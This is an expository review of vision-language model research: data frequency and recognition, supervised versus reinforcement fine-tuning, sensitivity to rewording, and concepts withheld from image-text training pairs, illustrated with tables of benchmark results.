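LLaVA-1.5 failed to recognise some ImageNet categories because too little of its training data connected images to the category names. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each name occurred in that data. The model recognised 82.7% of images from categories whose names occurred more than 10,000 times, but only 3.0% from those whose names occurred fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. CLIP's accuracy showed no such relationship with these counts, so the rare categories weren't simply harder to recognise.

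Frequent names could differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being more general, so the training experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation between frequency and accuracy. After fine-tuning only its adapter on ImageNet, LLaVA scored 85.7%, and its accuracy no longer depended on how often a name had occurred in the original data. Training on captions that included the category name also helped. On a test of 102 types of flower, it raised accuracy from 5.9% to 92.0%, compared with 97.6% for training on questions about the category.

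But training on the missing data alone caused forgetting. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia pages, then filtered them to make a 2,000-question test. Each question requires a model to recognise an object and recall a fact about it, such as where guinea pigs come from. Untuned LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 38.0%. After training on ImageNet alone, it scored 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although it was much better at recognising the objects. Training on ImageNet together with LLaVA's original instruction data raised the score to 49.8%. The instruction data evidently preserved the model's ability to answer questions that required more than a label.

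The VLMs in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the deficit may be much larger or smaller in current models. The practical lesson about mixing old and new data doesn't depend on the deficit's exact size.

### New card values and new directions

Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tasks whose rules or images changed after training. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and gave both methods the same amount of computation.

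In the card game, the model receives four playing cards, as text or as an image, and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. The prompt stated the current rule each time, so the model had the information it needed. To change only the images, the researchers trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones.

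In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city, using street photographs or descriptions of them. It learned to turn with compass directions such as "northeast", and then had to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". The test with new images used 18 routes in nine cities around the world, after the model had trained on routes in New York.

The table gives results in per cent. "Start" is the model after a short initial round of SFT, and both methods continued from there. The card game figures are the share of games solved, and the figures for new directions are the share of individual steps that were correct.

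| Task and input | What changed | Start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Colour of suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | Cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

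In all six tests, SFT made the model worse and RL improved it. The near-total collapse with new direction words may be partly due to the task's design, because a route ends after two failed attempts at a step. A model that outputs "east" instead of "left" at the first corner never reaches the later steps where it only has to go forward. The scores for new cities come from only 18 routes, and correspond to 3 routes at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. The fall after SFT is therefore a single route, but the gain from RL is too large to dismiss.

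RL and SFT usually performed more similarly on the rules used in training, but only RL's gains carried over to the new rules. In the card game with images, however, SFT also did poorly on the training rule. The researchers tried ten more combinations of learning rate and trainable parts, and none improved steadily beyond a 30% success rate. This weakens the case that SFT memorised its training examples in that task, since a model that had done so should at least do well on similar ones.

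In the same game, RL also made the model better at reading the cards, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT concentrated on the many reasoning tokens in each answer and neglected the few that named the cards. RL rewarded correct reading more directly, because the scoring program subtracted 1.5 points for misread cards. The two methods therefore also differed in the feedback they gave the model.

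RL also depended on SFT. Without an initial round of SFT, every RL run on the text version of the card game failed, because the model's rambling answers rarely contained anything the program could reward. In navigation, RL could not fix a model that SFT had already overfitted to compass directions. Both failures occurred because RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces.

### When supervised tuning generalises

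Chu and colleagues suspected that SFT itself caused the memorisation, because it persisted when they added examples containing mistakes and corrections. But the added examples all followed the same rule, so the model could still learn the answers without using the rule in the prompt. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the prompts instead. The tuned models then followed new versions of the instructions without getting worse at the original ones. Adding worked reasoning to the training answers helped with harder problems, such as card games with five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT matched or exceeded RL on their benchmarks. Chu and colleagues' SFT data thus seems to have had the same fault as the kitchen table example, where the question never changed.

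Longer training can sometimes reverse the harm, which Zhai and colleagues' results wouldn't predict. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on long worked solutions. Performance in other domains first fell, then recovered and improved as training continued, so a test partway through could wrongly suggest that SFT doesn't generalise. The outcome also depended on the quality of the solutions and the model's initial capability. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA's answers were single labels, which offer much less that could be useful for other tasks.

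A low training loss does not guarantee good generalisation. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy...*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-0528 with models trained on solutions written by gpt-oss-120b. The models trained on DeepSeek's solutions reached a much lower loss but did worse on reasoning benchmarks. Leaving out solutions that frequently branched into alternatives improved generalisation.

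For VLMs, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer an explanation based on the difficulty of the examples. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of RL in which the model answers each question several times. Each answer *k* receives a reward *r*<sub>k</sub>, and its influence on training depends on its advantage:

*A*<sub>k</sub> = (*r*<sub>k</sub> − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards + *δ*)

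where *δ* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the example teaches the model almost nothing. GRPO therefore skips examples that the model always gets wrong, while SFT trains on them like any others.

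Lu and colleagues sorted training examples by how often Qwen2.5-VL answered them correctly, then fine-tuned separate models on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones. The task was to name objects from 100 ImageNet categories. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on images it had always got wrong raised its accuracy by 7.1 points on ordinary photographs but lowered it by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, which shows objects as drawings, sculptures and other art. Training on medium examples improved both scores.

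They then compared ordinary SFT, GRPO, and SFT with the hard examples removed. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent. The average covers ImageNet-R, two tests of locating objects from descriptions, and a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The researchers trained separate models for the locating tests. I calculated the starting average from the individual scores.

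| Training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Average of four shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.3 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| SFT | 93.7 | 49.6 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 59.5 |
| SFT without hard examples | 91.4 | 55.9 | 62.1 |

Removing the hard examples, which made up only 13.5% of the classification data, moved SFT from behind GRPO to ahead of it on the shifted tests. GRPO improved on the starting model by only 0.4 points on average, so its lead over SFT on the full data came mainly from avoiding a drop in score. On ImageNet-R, all three methods left the model worse than before.

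Some "hard" images may have had poor labels, since an answer had to match the label exactly and even a correct synonym was marked wrong. If a task is entirely new, the model gets every example wrong, so filtering out the hard ones leaves nothing to train on. The model would learn nothing from GRPO either. Filtering suits tasks that the model can already do some of the time. Lu and colleagues didn't test it on changed rules like those in the card game.

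### What tuned reasoners lose elsewhere

Fine-tuning can have uneven effects on multimodal reasoners, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Learning Deliberately, Acting Intuitively*, Yu, Dong and Oyamada (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on about 8,000 geometry problems with diagrams, using SFT or GRPO. They tested it in-domain on GEOQA, on other visual mathematics with MathVerse, MathVista and MATH-Vision, and on more general benchmarks.

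| Test | Untuned | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEOQA | 46.6 | not reported | 54.9 |
| MathVerse | 48.2 | 29.1 | 50.6 |
| MathVista | 68.2 | 56.8 | 68.1 |
| MATH-Vision | 21.3 | 14.0 | 22.5 |
| MM-Vet | 67.1 | 46.2 | 60.8 |
| MMMU | 59.3 | 61.6 | 64.7 |
| SEED-Bench | 75.6 | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| POPE | 86.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |

SFT on geometry lowered all three scores on other mathematics, even though the subjects are related. It also lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions, by 20.9 points. But scores rose slightly on MMMU, SEED-Bench and POPE, where most answers are multiple-choice or yes/no. This could mean that the model can still recognise what a picture shows but has become worse at writing full answers, although the tests differ in content as well as format.

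GRPO did much less harm, and it improved two of the three other mathematics scores. But it lowered the MM-Vet score by 6.3 points, so training on rewards doesn't reliably protect abilities outside the tuned task.

The required answer format can strongly affect a model's score even on the task it was trained on. In one version of their method, Yu and colleagues rewarded the model for explaining the important visual clues in a separate block of its answer. When the test prompt asked for the same block, the model scored 28.9% on GEOQA, well below the untuned model. When the prompt didn't ask for it, the model scored 65.0%. A low score after tuning may therefore reflect the format of the test more than what the model has learned.

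A model that learned from text to refuse harmful requests can also become less likely to refuse them after visual tuning, even if the new examples contain nothing harmful. Ren and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models, where supervised fine-tuning improved reasoning while safety declined, but they did not test visual tuning.

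## How rewording a question changes the answer

The geometry-tuned model whose score depended heavily on the requested answer format is an extreme case of a common problem. Even broadly trained VLMs can give different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. Studies of this problem often mix three kinds of change that should affect a good model differently.

A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. A change of format keeps the question but asks for a different kind of output. A reversal changes a word or two, through an antonym or a negation, and the answer should change with it. For the photograph with the cup on the left and the plate on the right, the versions might be:

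| Change | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which object is on the left? | The cup |
| Paraphrase | Going from left to right, what comes first? | The cup |
| Format | Which object is on the left? (A) plate (B) cup. Reply with the letter. | B |
| Antonym | Which object is on the right? | The plate |
| Negation | Which object is not on the left? | The plate |

A model that always answers "the cup", no matter what changes, would pass the paraphrase test but fail both reversals. The answer should change after a reversal but not after a paraphrase, so a study needs both tests to show that a model understands the question.

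### Sixty-one ways to ask for a letter

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested eight open VLMs and two proprietary ones on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks: MMStar (single images), MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) and MVBench (videos). They kept the images, videos and substance of the questions the same and varied the instructions and layout. The baseline prompt adds one sentence, "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Changes in the other 60 prompts include misspelling or lengthening that sentence, putting everything in a data format such as JSON, asking for reasoning, threatening penalties, offering a $100 tip and assigning the model a role.

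The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the ten models on MMStar. With "Letter on last line", the reply only has to end with the letter of the chosen answer, so the model can reason first. "Extra options" adds three ways to avoid answering, such as "Not sure".

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5 38B | Qwen2-VL 7B | Molmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.5 | 51.5 | 68.5 | 56.0 | 55.9 |
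| Baseline, misspelled | 52.1 | 51.5 | 68.1 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Letter on last line | 62.3 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 55.5 | 51.2 |
| Extra options | 53.1 | 51.7 | 67.4 | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| "Act as a careless student" | 28.3 | 20.1 | 64.9 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

Giving Gemini the role of a careless student lowers its score by 31 points here and by 40 on MMMU-Pro, although the paper's headline figure is a deviation of up to 15%. Real paraphrases change scores much less. Four of the prompts garble the baseline sentence with misspellings, jumbled word order, capitals or stray punctuation. On MMStar, every model except the smallest, InternVL2.5 1B, stays within 2.6 points of its baseline on all four.

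Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to phrasing because their developers have trained them more thoroughly to follow instructions. But the study tested only two proprietary models, and much of the variation in their scores comes from whether the prompt lets them reason before answering. GPT-4o gains 8.8 points on MMStar when it can reason first and give its answer letter on the last line. On MMMU-Pro, it rises from 53.5% to 68.0% with a prompt that asks it to reason step by step. Seven of the eight open models do worse on MMStar when the letter goes on the last line. The choice of prompt can also reverse a ranking. Qwen2-VL 7B beats GPT-4o by 2.5 points with the baseline prompt but trails it by 6.8 when both may reason first.

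The careless-student prompt describes someone who overlooks details and makes frequent mistakes. The proprietary models follow it and their accuracy falls, while the open models' scores stay steady, which means that they largely ignored the instruction. The proprietary models are doing what the user asked, so it would be odd to count their lower accuracy as a failure under the definition of misalignment used here. Similarly, a model that chooses "Not sure" loses accuracy but may be giving an honest answer.

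Some other drops in accuracy are hard to justify. Adding "(A/A/A/A)" to the baseline sentence reduces Molmo's accuracy from 55.9% to 35.4%, perhaps because the model copies the "A". No other model loses more than 1.6 percentage points.

### Rephrasing compared with reversal

*Promptception* never reverses a question, so it can't show whether a model would respond to the reversal. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 open models from seven families on both reversed questions and rewordings that keep the meaning. Six of its seven datasets show two images side by side and ask for a comparison, such as "Which animal has longer fur?", with "Left" and "Right" as the options. The seventh, MMBench, has one image per question and an average of 3.7 options.

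A language model rewrote each question as an instruction, as a shorter question and as a wordier one. It also reversed the question's meaning by adding "not", substituting an antonym or replacing "more" with "less". The researchers made matching changes to the images. Blurring, brightening or rotating them does not change the correct answer, but swapping the two images or replacing the correct one with an image that no longer fits the question does.

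Consistency is the share of cases in which the answer stays the same after a rephrasing or changes after a reversal. It doesn't require either answer to be correct. To combine correctness with confidence, Schmalfuss and colleagues define a reliability score:

reliability = (2 · accuracy − 1) · certainty

Certainty depends on how many options the model treats as likely. A statistical method called conformal prediction builds a set of likely options that should contain the correct one about 90% of the time. Certainty is 1 if the set has one option and 0 if it includes all of them. On a two-option dataset, a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and an average certainty of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.3. Negative reliability means the model is confidently wrong.

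These scores need an adjustment for guessing, because a negation can make a question easier. If one of three objects is red, "Which object is red?" has one correct answer and "Which object is not red?" has two. The adjusted score is

*s*′ = (*s* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *s* is the raw score and *r* the score expected from guessing. (If *s* is below *r*, the denominator is *r*.) An accuracy of 70% on the first question becomes 0.55, while 80% on the second becomes only 0.40. On MMBench, the models seemed to do better on negated questions until the researchers made this adjustment.

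The next table gives adjusted averages over all models and datasets, where 0 is the level of random guessing and 1 is a perfect score. MMBench doesn't allow the more/less change or either of the last two picture changes.

| Change | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | – |
| Question to instruction | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Shorter question | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Wordier question | 0.42 | 0.63 |
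| "Not" added | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Antonym | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| "More" to "less" | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Blurred image | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Brightened image | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Rotated image | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Images swapped | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Correct image replaced | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that VLMs tolerate rephrasing better than changes of meaning, in both words and pictures. Their consistency scores exaggerate the difference, because a model that always answers "Left" scores as perfectly consistent after a rephrasing and completely inconsistent after a reversal, though it understands neither version. Accuracy avoids this flaw and still drops most for antonyms. But brightening an image lowers accuracy as much as adding "not", and swapping the images doesn't lower it, even though the swap reverses the correct answer. The conclusion is therefore sound for antonyms but less well supported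 as a general rule.

### Eight ways to ask for a colour

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana. A model can answer "blue", which fits the image, or "yellow", which fits its language prior. They tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2 on 100 such images each, using eight wordings of the question, and recorded which colour word scored higher in the model's last layer.

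On average, the seven other wordings gave the same colour as the original in 93.9% of cases. All eight wordings gave the same colour on 81.7% of images. If the disagreements were spread at random, that figure would be only about 64% (0.939 to the seventh power), so they must be concentrated in a minority of images. A plausible explanation is that the two colours have nearly equal scores on those images, so a slight change of wording can change which one scores higher.

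However, the eight wordings are very similar. They include "What color is the banana?", "Identify the color of the banana" and "The banana in this image is what color?", and all of them contain "color" and the object's name. A model that used only those two words would pass easily. "Going from left to right, what comes first?" is a harder paraphrase because it shares little with "Which object is on the left?" except the word "left".

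### Does the model match keywords?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used images in which the usual sizes of two objects are reversed. When they asked "Which is smaller?" instead of their usual "Which is bigger?", agreement fell to between 48% and 54%. They take this as a sign that the models match keywords rather than compare the objects.

Keyword matching means answering from the associations of a few prominent words without working out how the words combine. A model that associates "object", "left" and "photograph" with "cup" might answer "cup" even if the question contains "not". CLIP behaved much like this in Kamath and colleagues' negation test.

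The figure of about 50% doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation. The paper doesn't define agreement for the reversed question. If it means naming the same object both times, a model whose answers didn't change when "bigger" became "smaller" would score near 100%, and one that handled the change correctly would score near 0%. If it means correctly switching to the other object, those scores are reversed, so neither model would score about 50% under either definition. The models may have handled the reversal correctly on only half the images, or their answers to the reversed question may have been close to guesses. The result is good evidence that the models don't reliably compare sizes, but it doesn't establish what they do instead.

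The *PARC* results for NYU-Depth V2, one of the two-image datasets, give a clearer sign that models ignore words. The adjusted consistency for antonyms is −0.34, which means that the models changed their answer in only 33% of cases, whereas guessing would have changed it in half. When the researchers swapped the images, the models changed their answer about 62% of the time, so they evidently responded more to the pictures than to the antonym. This also makes it unlikely that they were just answering "Left" out of habit. The failure isn't uniform, since antonyms changed the answer in 74% of cases on MIT-States, which compares the states of objects.

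*Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests some newer models on a benchmark whose images show one scene from two viewpoints. The questions come in sets of four that combine two people with two actions. For instance, one person in a white top is pointing at flowers, and another in black is holding a watering can. The correct answer to "Is the person wearing a white top pointing at flowers?" is yes, but if the question asks whether that person is holding a watering can, the correct answer is no. A model that only checks whether the people and actions mentioned appear somewhere in the images will always answer yes, because they all do.

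The table gives results in per cent for the questions that confuse two people. "Pair" requires correct answers to both a yes question and the matching no question. The last column is the share of errors in which the model wrongly answered yes.

| Model | Single questions | Pair | Errors that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 52.4 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 39.7 | 52.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4 | 36.9 | 39.1 |
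| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1 | 41.3 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.8 | 18.5 | 86.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Gemma 3 fits the keyword account. Its pair score is below chance, and most of its errors are answering "yes" when the correct answer is "no", though a general preference for "yes" would produce the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't fit the account, because their pair scores are close to the square of their single scores, as expected if mistakes on the two questions were unrelated. Both models often answer the questions wrong, but they don't systematically overlook the phrase that changed.

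Park and colleagues also tested what happens when a model can't combine the words of a request. They asked it to describe one of two images while blocking attention between text tokens in a few layers at a time. The model described the wrong image more often when they blocked this attention in the middle layers, around 13 to 20 in LLaVA-OneVision. The exchange of information between words in those layers seems to help the model find the part of the picture that the whole request refers to. If the exchange is weak, the answer may follow only part of the question.

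### Unfamiliar wording or faulty scoring?

Accuracy could drop after rewording because the new prompt is unlike the training data, or because the evaluation program can't recognise the form of a correct reply. Ismithdeen and colleagues searched each reply for an option letter, then asked GPT-4o mini to infer the choice if the search failed. They counted a reply as wrong if neither method worked, but excluded cases where GPT-4o refused to answer on safety grounds.

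In a manual check of the MMStar results, the extracted letter matched a human reading in 99.3% of GPT-4o's replies and 99.7% of InternVL2.5 38B's. Extraction errors therefore can't explain GPT-4o's gain of nearly nine points from the last-line prompt. Chance variation between runs can't explain a change that large in the open models either, since their scores on repeated runs had a standard deviation below 0.3 points. But the manual check covered only those two models. It didn't include InternVL2.5 1B, which fell from 60.6% to 37.0% on MVBench when the prompt warned of a penalty for mistakes, so unreadable replies might account for some of that drop. The proprietary models' MVBench scores come from only 100 videos, so small differences in them mean little.

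In the colour test, InternVL2 26B favoured the image's colour on only 55–57% of images after "Can you tell me the color of the banana?" or "Describe the color of the banana in the image", compared with more than 76% for the other wordings. The scoring method may explain the gap. The test compares the scores of the two colour words as the first word of the reply, but a natural reply to the first question starts with "Yes" and one to the second with "The". The scores may therefore have little to do with what the model would go on to write.

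Demonstrating a distribution effect would require comparing wordings that are common in a model's training data with rare ones. None of the three studies of wording does this, but the results in *Promptception* give a strong hint of such an effect. Its baseline sentence is almost identical to one that LLaVA-1.5's instruction data attaches to multiple-choice questions. Six of the 61 prompts consistently beat the baseline for open models, and all six keep the baseline sentence, changing only the layout around it or adding a note about video frames. Prompts that replace the sentence usually do worse, even when they are just as clear to a person. A natural explanation is that models do better with wording familiar from training, although short, direct requests may simply be easier to follow.

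Changing a question's format can also change the task. When GPT-4o is allowed to reason before it answers, it can use more computation, so its higher score doesn't mean that the baseline wording was unfamiliar. Listing the answer options can even change the route that visual information takes through a model, as Salazar and colleagues found for object names. A fair test of paraphrasing should therefore change the wording but keep the format fixed.

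### What varied instructions can teach

If unfamiliar wording is part of the problem, training on more varied instructions should help. In Lin and Zhang's work on supervised fine-tuning, varied prompts stopped models from ignoring new rules. The *PARC* results are also consistent with this explanation, though they only show correlations. Cambrian 8B, trained on about 10 million carefully selected examples, has an average reliability of 0.28, compared with 0.06 for Qwen-VL, which was trained on 1.4 billion mostly web-collected examples. But the two models differ in many other ways, and reliability also rises with size within most model families.

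Comparisons within a model family are a little more informative. Qwen-VL Chat, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-VL, has a reliability of 0.11 and a consistency of 0.37, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for Qwen-VL. A version of CogVLM tuned to locate objects has a reliability of −0.12, while the chat version has 0.26. Narrow tuning seems to have harmed CogVLM in the same way as it harmed models in the fine-tuning experiments on digits.

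The type of variety should matter as well, because paraphrases teach a model which differences in wording to ignore but not which ones change the answer. If developers train a model on a thousand paraphrases of "Which object is on the left?", it will learn to give the same answer to each, but nothing in the training penalises it for giving that answer to "Which object is on the right?" too. To teach the difference, developers need to include both questions about the same photograph, with "the cup" as the answer to one and "the plate" as the answer to the other.

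## Concepts the model never saw paired with words

A vision-language model (VLM) can understand a question and still fail because it can't name what the picture shows. A vision encoder trained on labelled photographs can tell zebras from horses, and a language model can explain what a zebra is without having processed a picture of one. Suppose developers join the two with an adapter and train the combination on image-text pairs that include no zebras. Will the resulting VLM be able to name a zebra in a photograph?

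A vision-language model could link images of a concept to words it never saw paired with them if its image and word vectors had the same layout. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem with translation. Researchers found in 2013 that a linear map fitted to some English words and their Spanish equivalents could also translate other words, because the word vectors had similar relationships to one another in both languages. If the layouts had been different, the map would have worked only for the words used to fit it.

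As early as 2015, *Deep Compositional Captioning* described a captioning model with a special mechanism for naming objects that appear in no image-sentence pair, using separate image datasets and separate text. Large models may no longer need such a mechanism. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as vision models and language models grow, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. Gideoni and colleagues think images and text differ too much for this, and tested their view by withholding zebras and other concepts from the training pairs.

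### When a linear map exists

Let *v*<sub>i</sub> be the image vector for concept *i*, averaged over several pictures, and *w*<sub>i</sub> its text vector. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map *T* with *T*(*v*<sub>i</sub>) = *w*<sub>i</sub> for every concept exists if and only if, for every choice of numbers *a*<sub>i</sub>,

Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub> = 0 implies Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub> = 0

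A linear map can send every image vector to its text vector exactly when any linear combination that cancels out among the image vectors also cancels out among the text vectors. The condition is necessary because a linear map sends zero to zero. It is sufficient because we can pick independent image vectors that span the rest and define the map by sending each one to its text vector. The condition then ensures that the map also sends the other image vectors to their text vectors.

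Suppose the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes". If the text vectors have the same relationship, a map fitted to horses and stripes will send a zebra image to the word "zebra" without any zebra pairs.

Sharing simple analogies isn't enough. In the paper's example, four concepts have these values:

| Concept | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
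| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

A is to B as C is to D in both columns, since A − B and C − D are both −1 for images and both (−1, 0) for text. But D's image value is four times A's, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) must send D to (4, 4) instead of (4, 2). In the theorem's terms, 4A − D is zero for images but (0, 2) for text, because the second text coordinate is not a fixed multiple of the image value.

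Whether a linear map exists in this example depends on its direction. A map from text to images exists because it only has to keep the first coordinate and drop the second.

### Do pictures and words have the same layout?

Gideoni and colleagues took pairs of COCO photographs and compared the similarity of the images with the similarity of their captions. Two city scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 as images but 0.44 as captions, since one caption mentions red double-decker buses and the other a building with a spire. Two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions (0.97) but very different images (−0.06). For about 2% of pairs, the two similarities differed by more than 0.4.

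Over the whole dataset, image and text similarities typically differed 3.3 times as much as the similarities from two text encoders. The choice of text encoders limits this comparison, because they were a larger and a smaller model from one family. Two image encoders from different families, DINOv3 and CLIP's, differed by 10.9 times the same baseline on the same pictures. The measure is evidently very sensitive to how a model was trained, so we can't attribute the gap between images and text to the medium alone. Different similarities also rule out only linear maps that preserve distances.

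The second comparison used analogies. The researchers collected images for 746 words from a standard set of text analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". For this example, they calculated queen − king + man and checked whether "woman" was among the ten nearest concepts. Text encoders succeeded on more than 75% of 15,455 analogies, and image encoders on fewer than 45%. Some of the words are hard to illustrate, including the names of countries and cities and words such as "unreasonable".

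Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map between image and text representations can preserve the concepts. The theorem doesn't support this for maps from images to text, the direction in which a VLM's adapter works. An analogy that holds in text but not in images rules out a linear map from text to images. Analogies that hold only in images would rule out a linear adapter, but we can't tell from the reported accuracies how many of those there are.

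The number of concepts is also a problem. One common size of image encoder produces vectors with 768 dimensions, so 746 concept vectors can all be linearly independent. If they are, no combination of them cancels out, so the theorem's condition holds automatically and an exact linear map exists. But that map might just memorize the 746 pairs. Only an experiment can show whether a map learned from other concepts extends to a new one, such as the zebra.

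### Withholding the zebras

The researchers built two small models by joining an image classifier, ViT-B/16, to a language model, GPT-2 small. One generated captions and the other retrieved the best text for an image. In both, they trained only linear layers on COCO and kept ViT-B/16 and GPT-2 frozen. They also trained a modified LLaVA-1.5 7B. They replaced its CLIP encoder with a classifier trained on ImageNet, because CLIP has already learned from images paired with words, and they updated the language model with LoRA instead of full tuning to limit forgetting.

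The researchers trained the small models without examples of five concepts: zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. For LLaVA, they added ten more, including violin, flamingo and volcano, and trained three models, each without five of the fifteen. They removed a training pair if its text contained the concept's name or if CLIP classified the image as probably showing the concept. This removed at most 9% of the data.

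All the concepts are ImageNet categories, which the encoders classify well. For LLaVA, the researchers also checked that the language model could still answer questions such as "What is a zebra?" after training. They showed each generative model about 100 images per concept and counted an answer as correct if it contained the concept's name. The retrieval model chose among 1,000 texts, one per ImageNet category. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

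| Model | Without the concepts' pairs | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8 (0.2–9.2) | 81.0 (47.3–99.4) |
| Small generator | 1.2 (0.0–3.0) | 84.0 (57.9–98.6) |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 21.5 (11.9–32.8) | 87.3 (80.0–94.1) |

The intervals are wide because they reflect variation between concepts, and the small models had only five concepts. Even so, the intervals are far from overlapping. These VLMs usually won't name the zebra in the opening question.

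The LLaVA model trained without zebra pairs often gives wrong answers that are close to the right ones. It described one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe", an umbrella as a kite, and a pizza as a round pie with a crust. The adapter seems to map an unfamiliar image to roughly the right region of the language model's embedding space, where the language model picks the nearest concept it has learned to connect with pictures.

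More complex adapters barely helped. In the small generator, a multi-layer network reached 2.0% and an attention block 2.2%, compared with 1.2% for the linear layer, so the linear layer's simplicity doesn't explain the failure. With the full data, all three reached 84.0–85.9%. Those results also count against calling the representations "unalignable", since a single linear layer can connect a zebra's image to its name once it has trained on examples.

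### Why LLaVA still names one in five

LLaVA's 21.5% accuracy could mean that larger models generalise a little better across the gap. It could also come from guessing, because a long description of a bathroom is likely to mention a toothbrush whether or not the model has detected one. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by asking only for the main object and limiting the answer to eight tokens. Accuracy was still 19.6%, so guessing explains little of the original score.

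Leaked training data is a more plausible explanation. In an early run, the filter matched "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs it missed were enough for the model to detect toothbrushes much more often. When the researchers used a stricter image filter, accuracy fell to around half the reported values. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because a stricter filter also removes pictures that only resemble the concept and might have helped the adapter. Either way, 21.5% probably overestimates what LLaVA can do with no pairs at all.

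The toothbrush accident is also encouraging. If 20 pairs make a clear difference, a developer who knows which concepts are missing can teach them to the model with only a few examples.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't withhold concepts from a LLaVA with its usual CLIP encoder. An ImageNet classifier may be an especially hard case because it is trained to separate zebras from 999 other categories, but not to represent them as striped and horse-like. Its image vectors may then have a direction that photographs without zebras barely use, so the adapter would have little evidence about how to map it.

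However, using CLIP as the encoder doesn't seem to remove the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' study of image classification, LLaVA-1.5 with its usual CLIP encoder rarely recognised categories whose names were scarce in LLaVA's training data, although CLIP itself did much better. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the held-out experiment.

Current models train on far more image-text pairs, and developers often train the encoder together with the language model. Few everyday objects can be entirely missing from that data, so the experiment is more relevant to things that the web seldom shows with their names, such as a company's internal parts or a product released after training ended.

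### Thirty-seven encoders, six tests

Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the same misalignment causes many other VLM failures. To test this, they trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their vision encoder. Eleven encoders were standard ones, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and the other 26 were fine-tuned versions. All had the same architecture, so size couldn't explain any differences.

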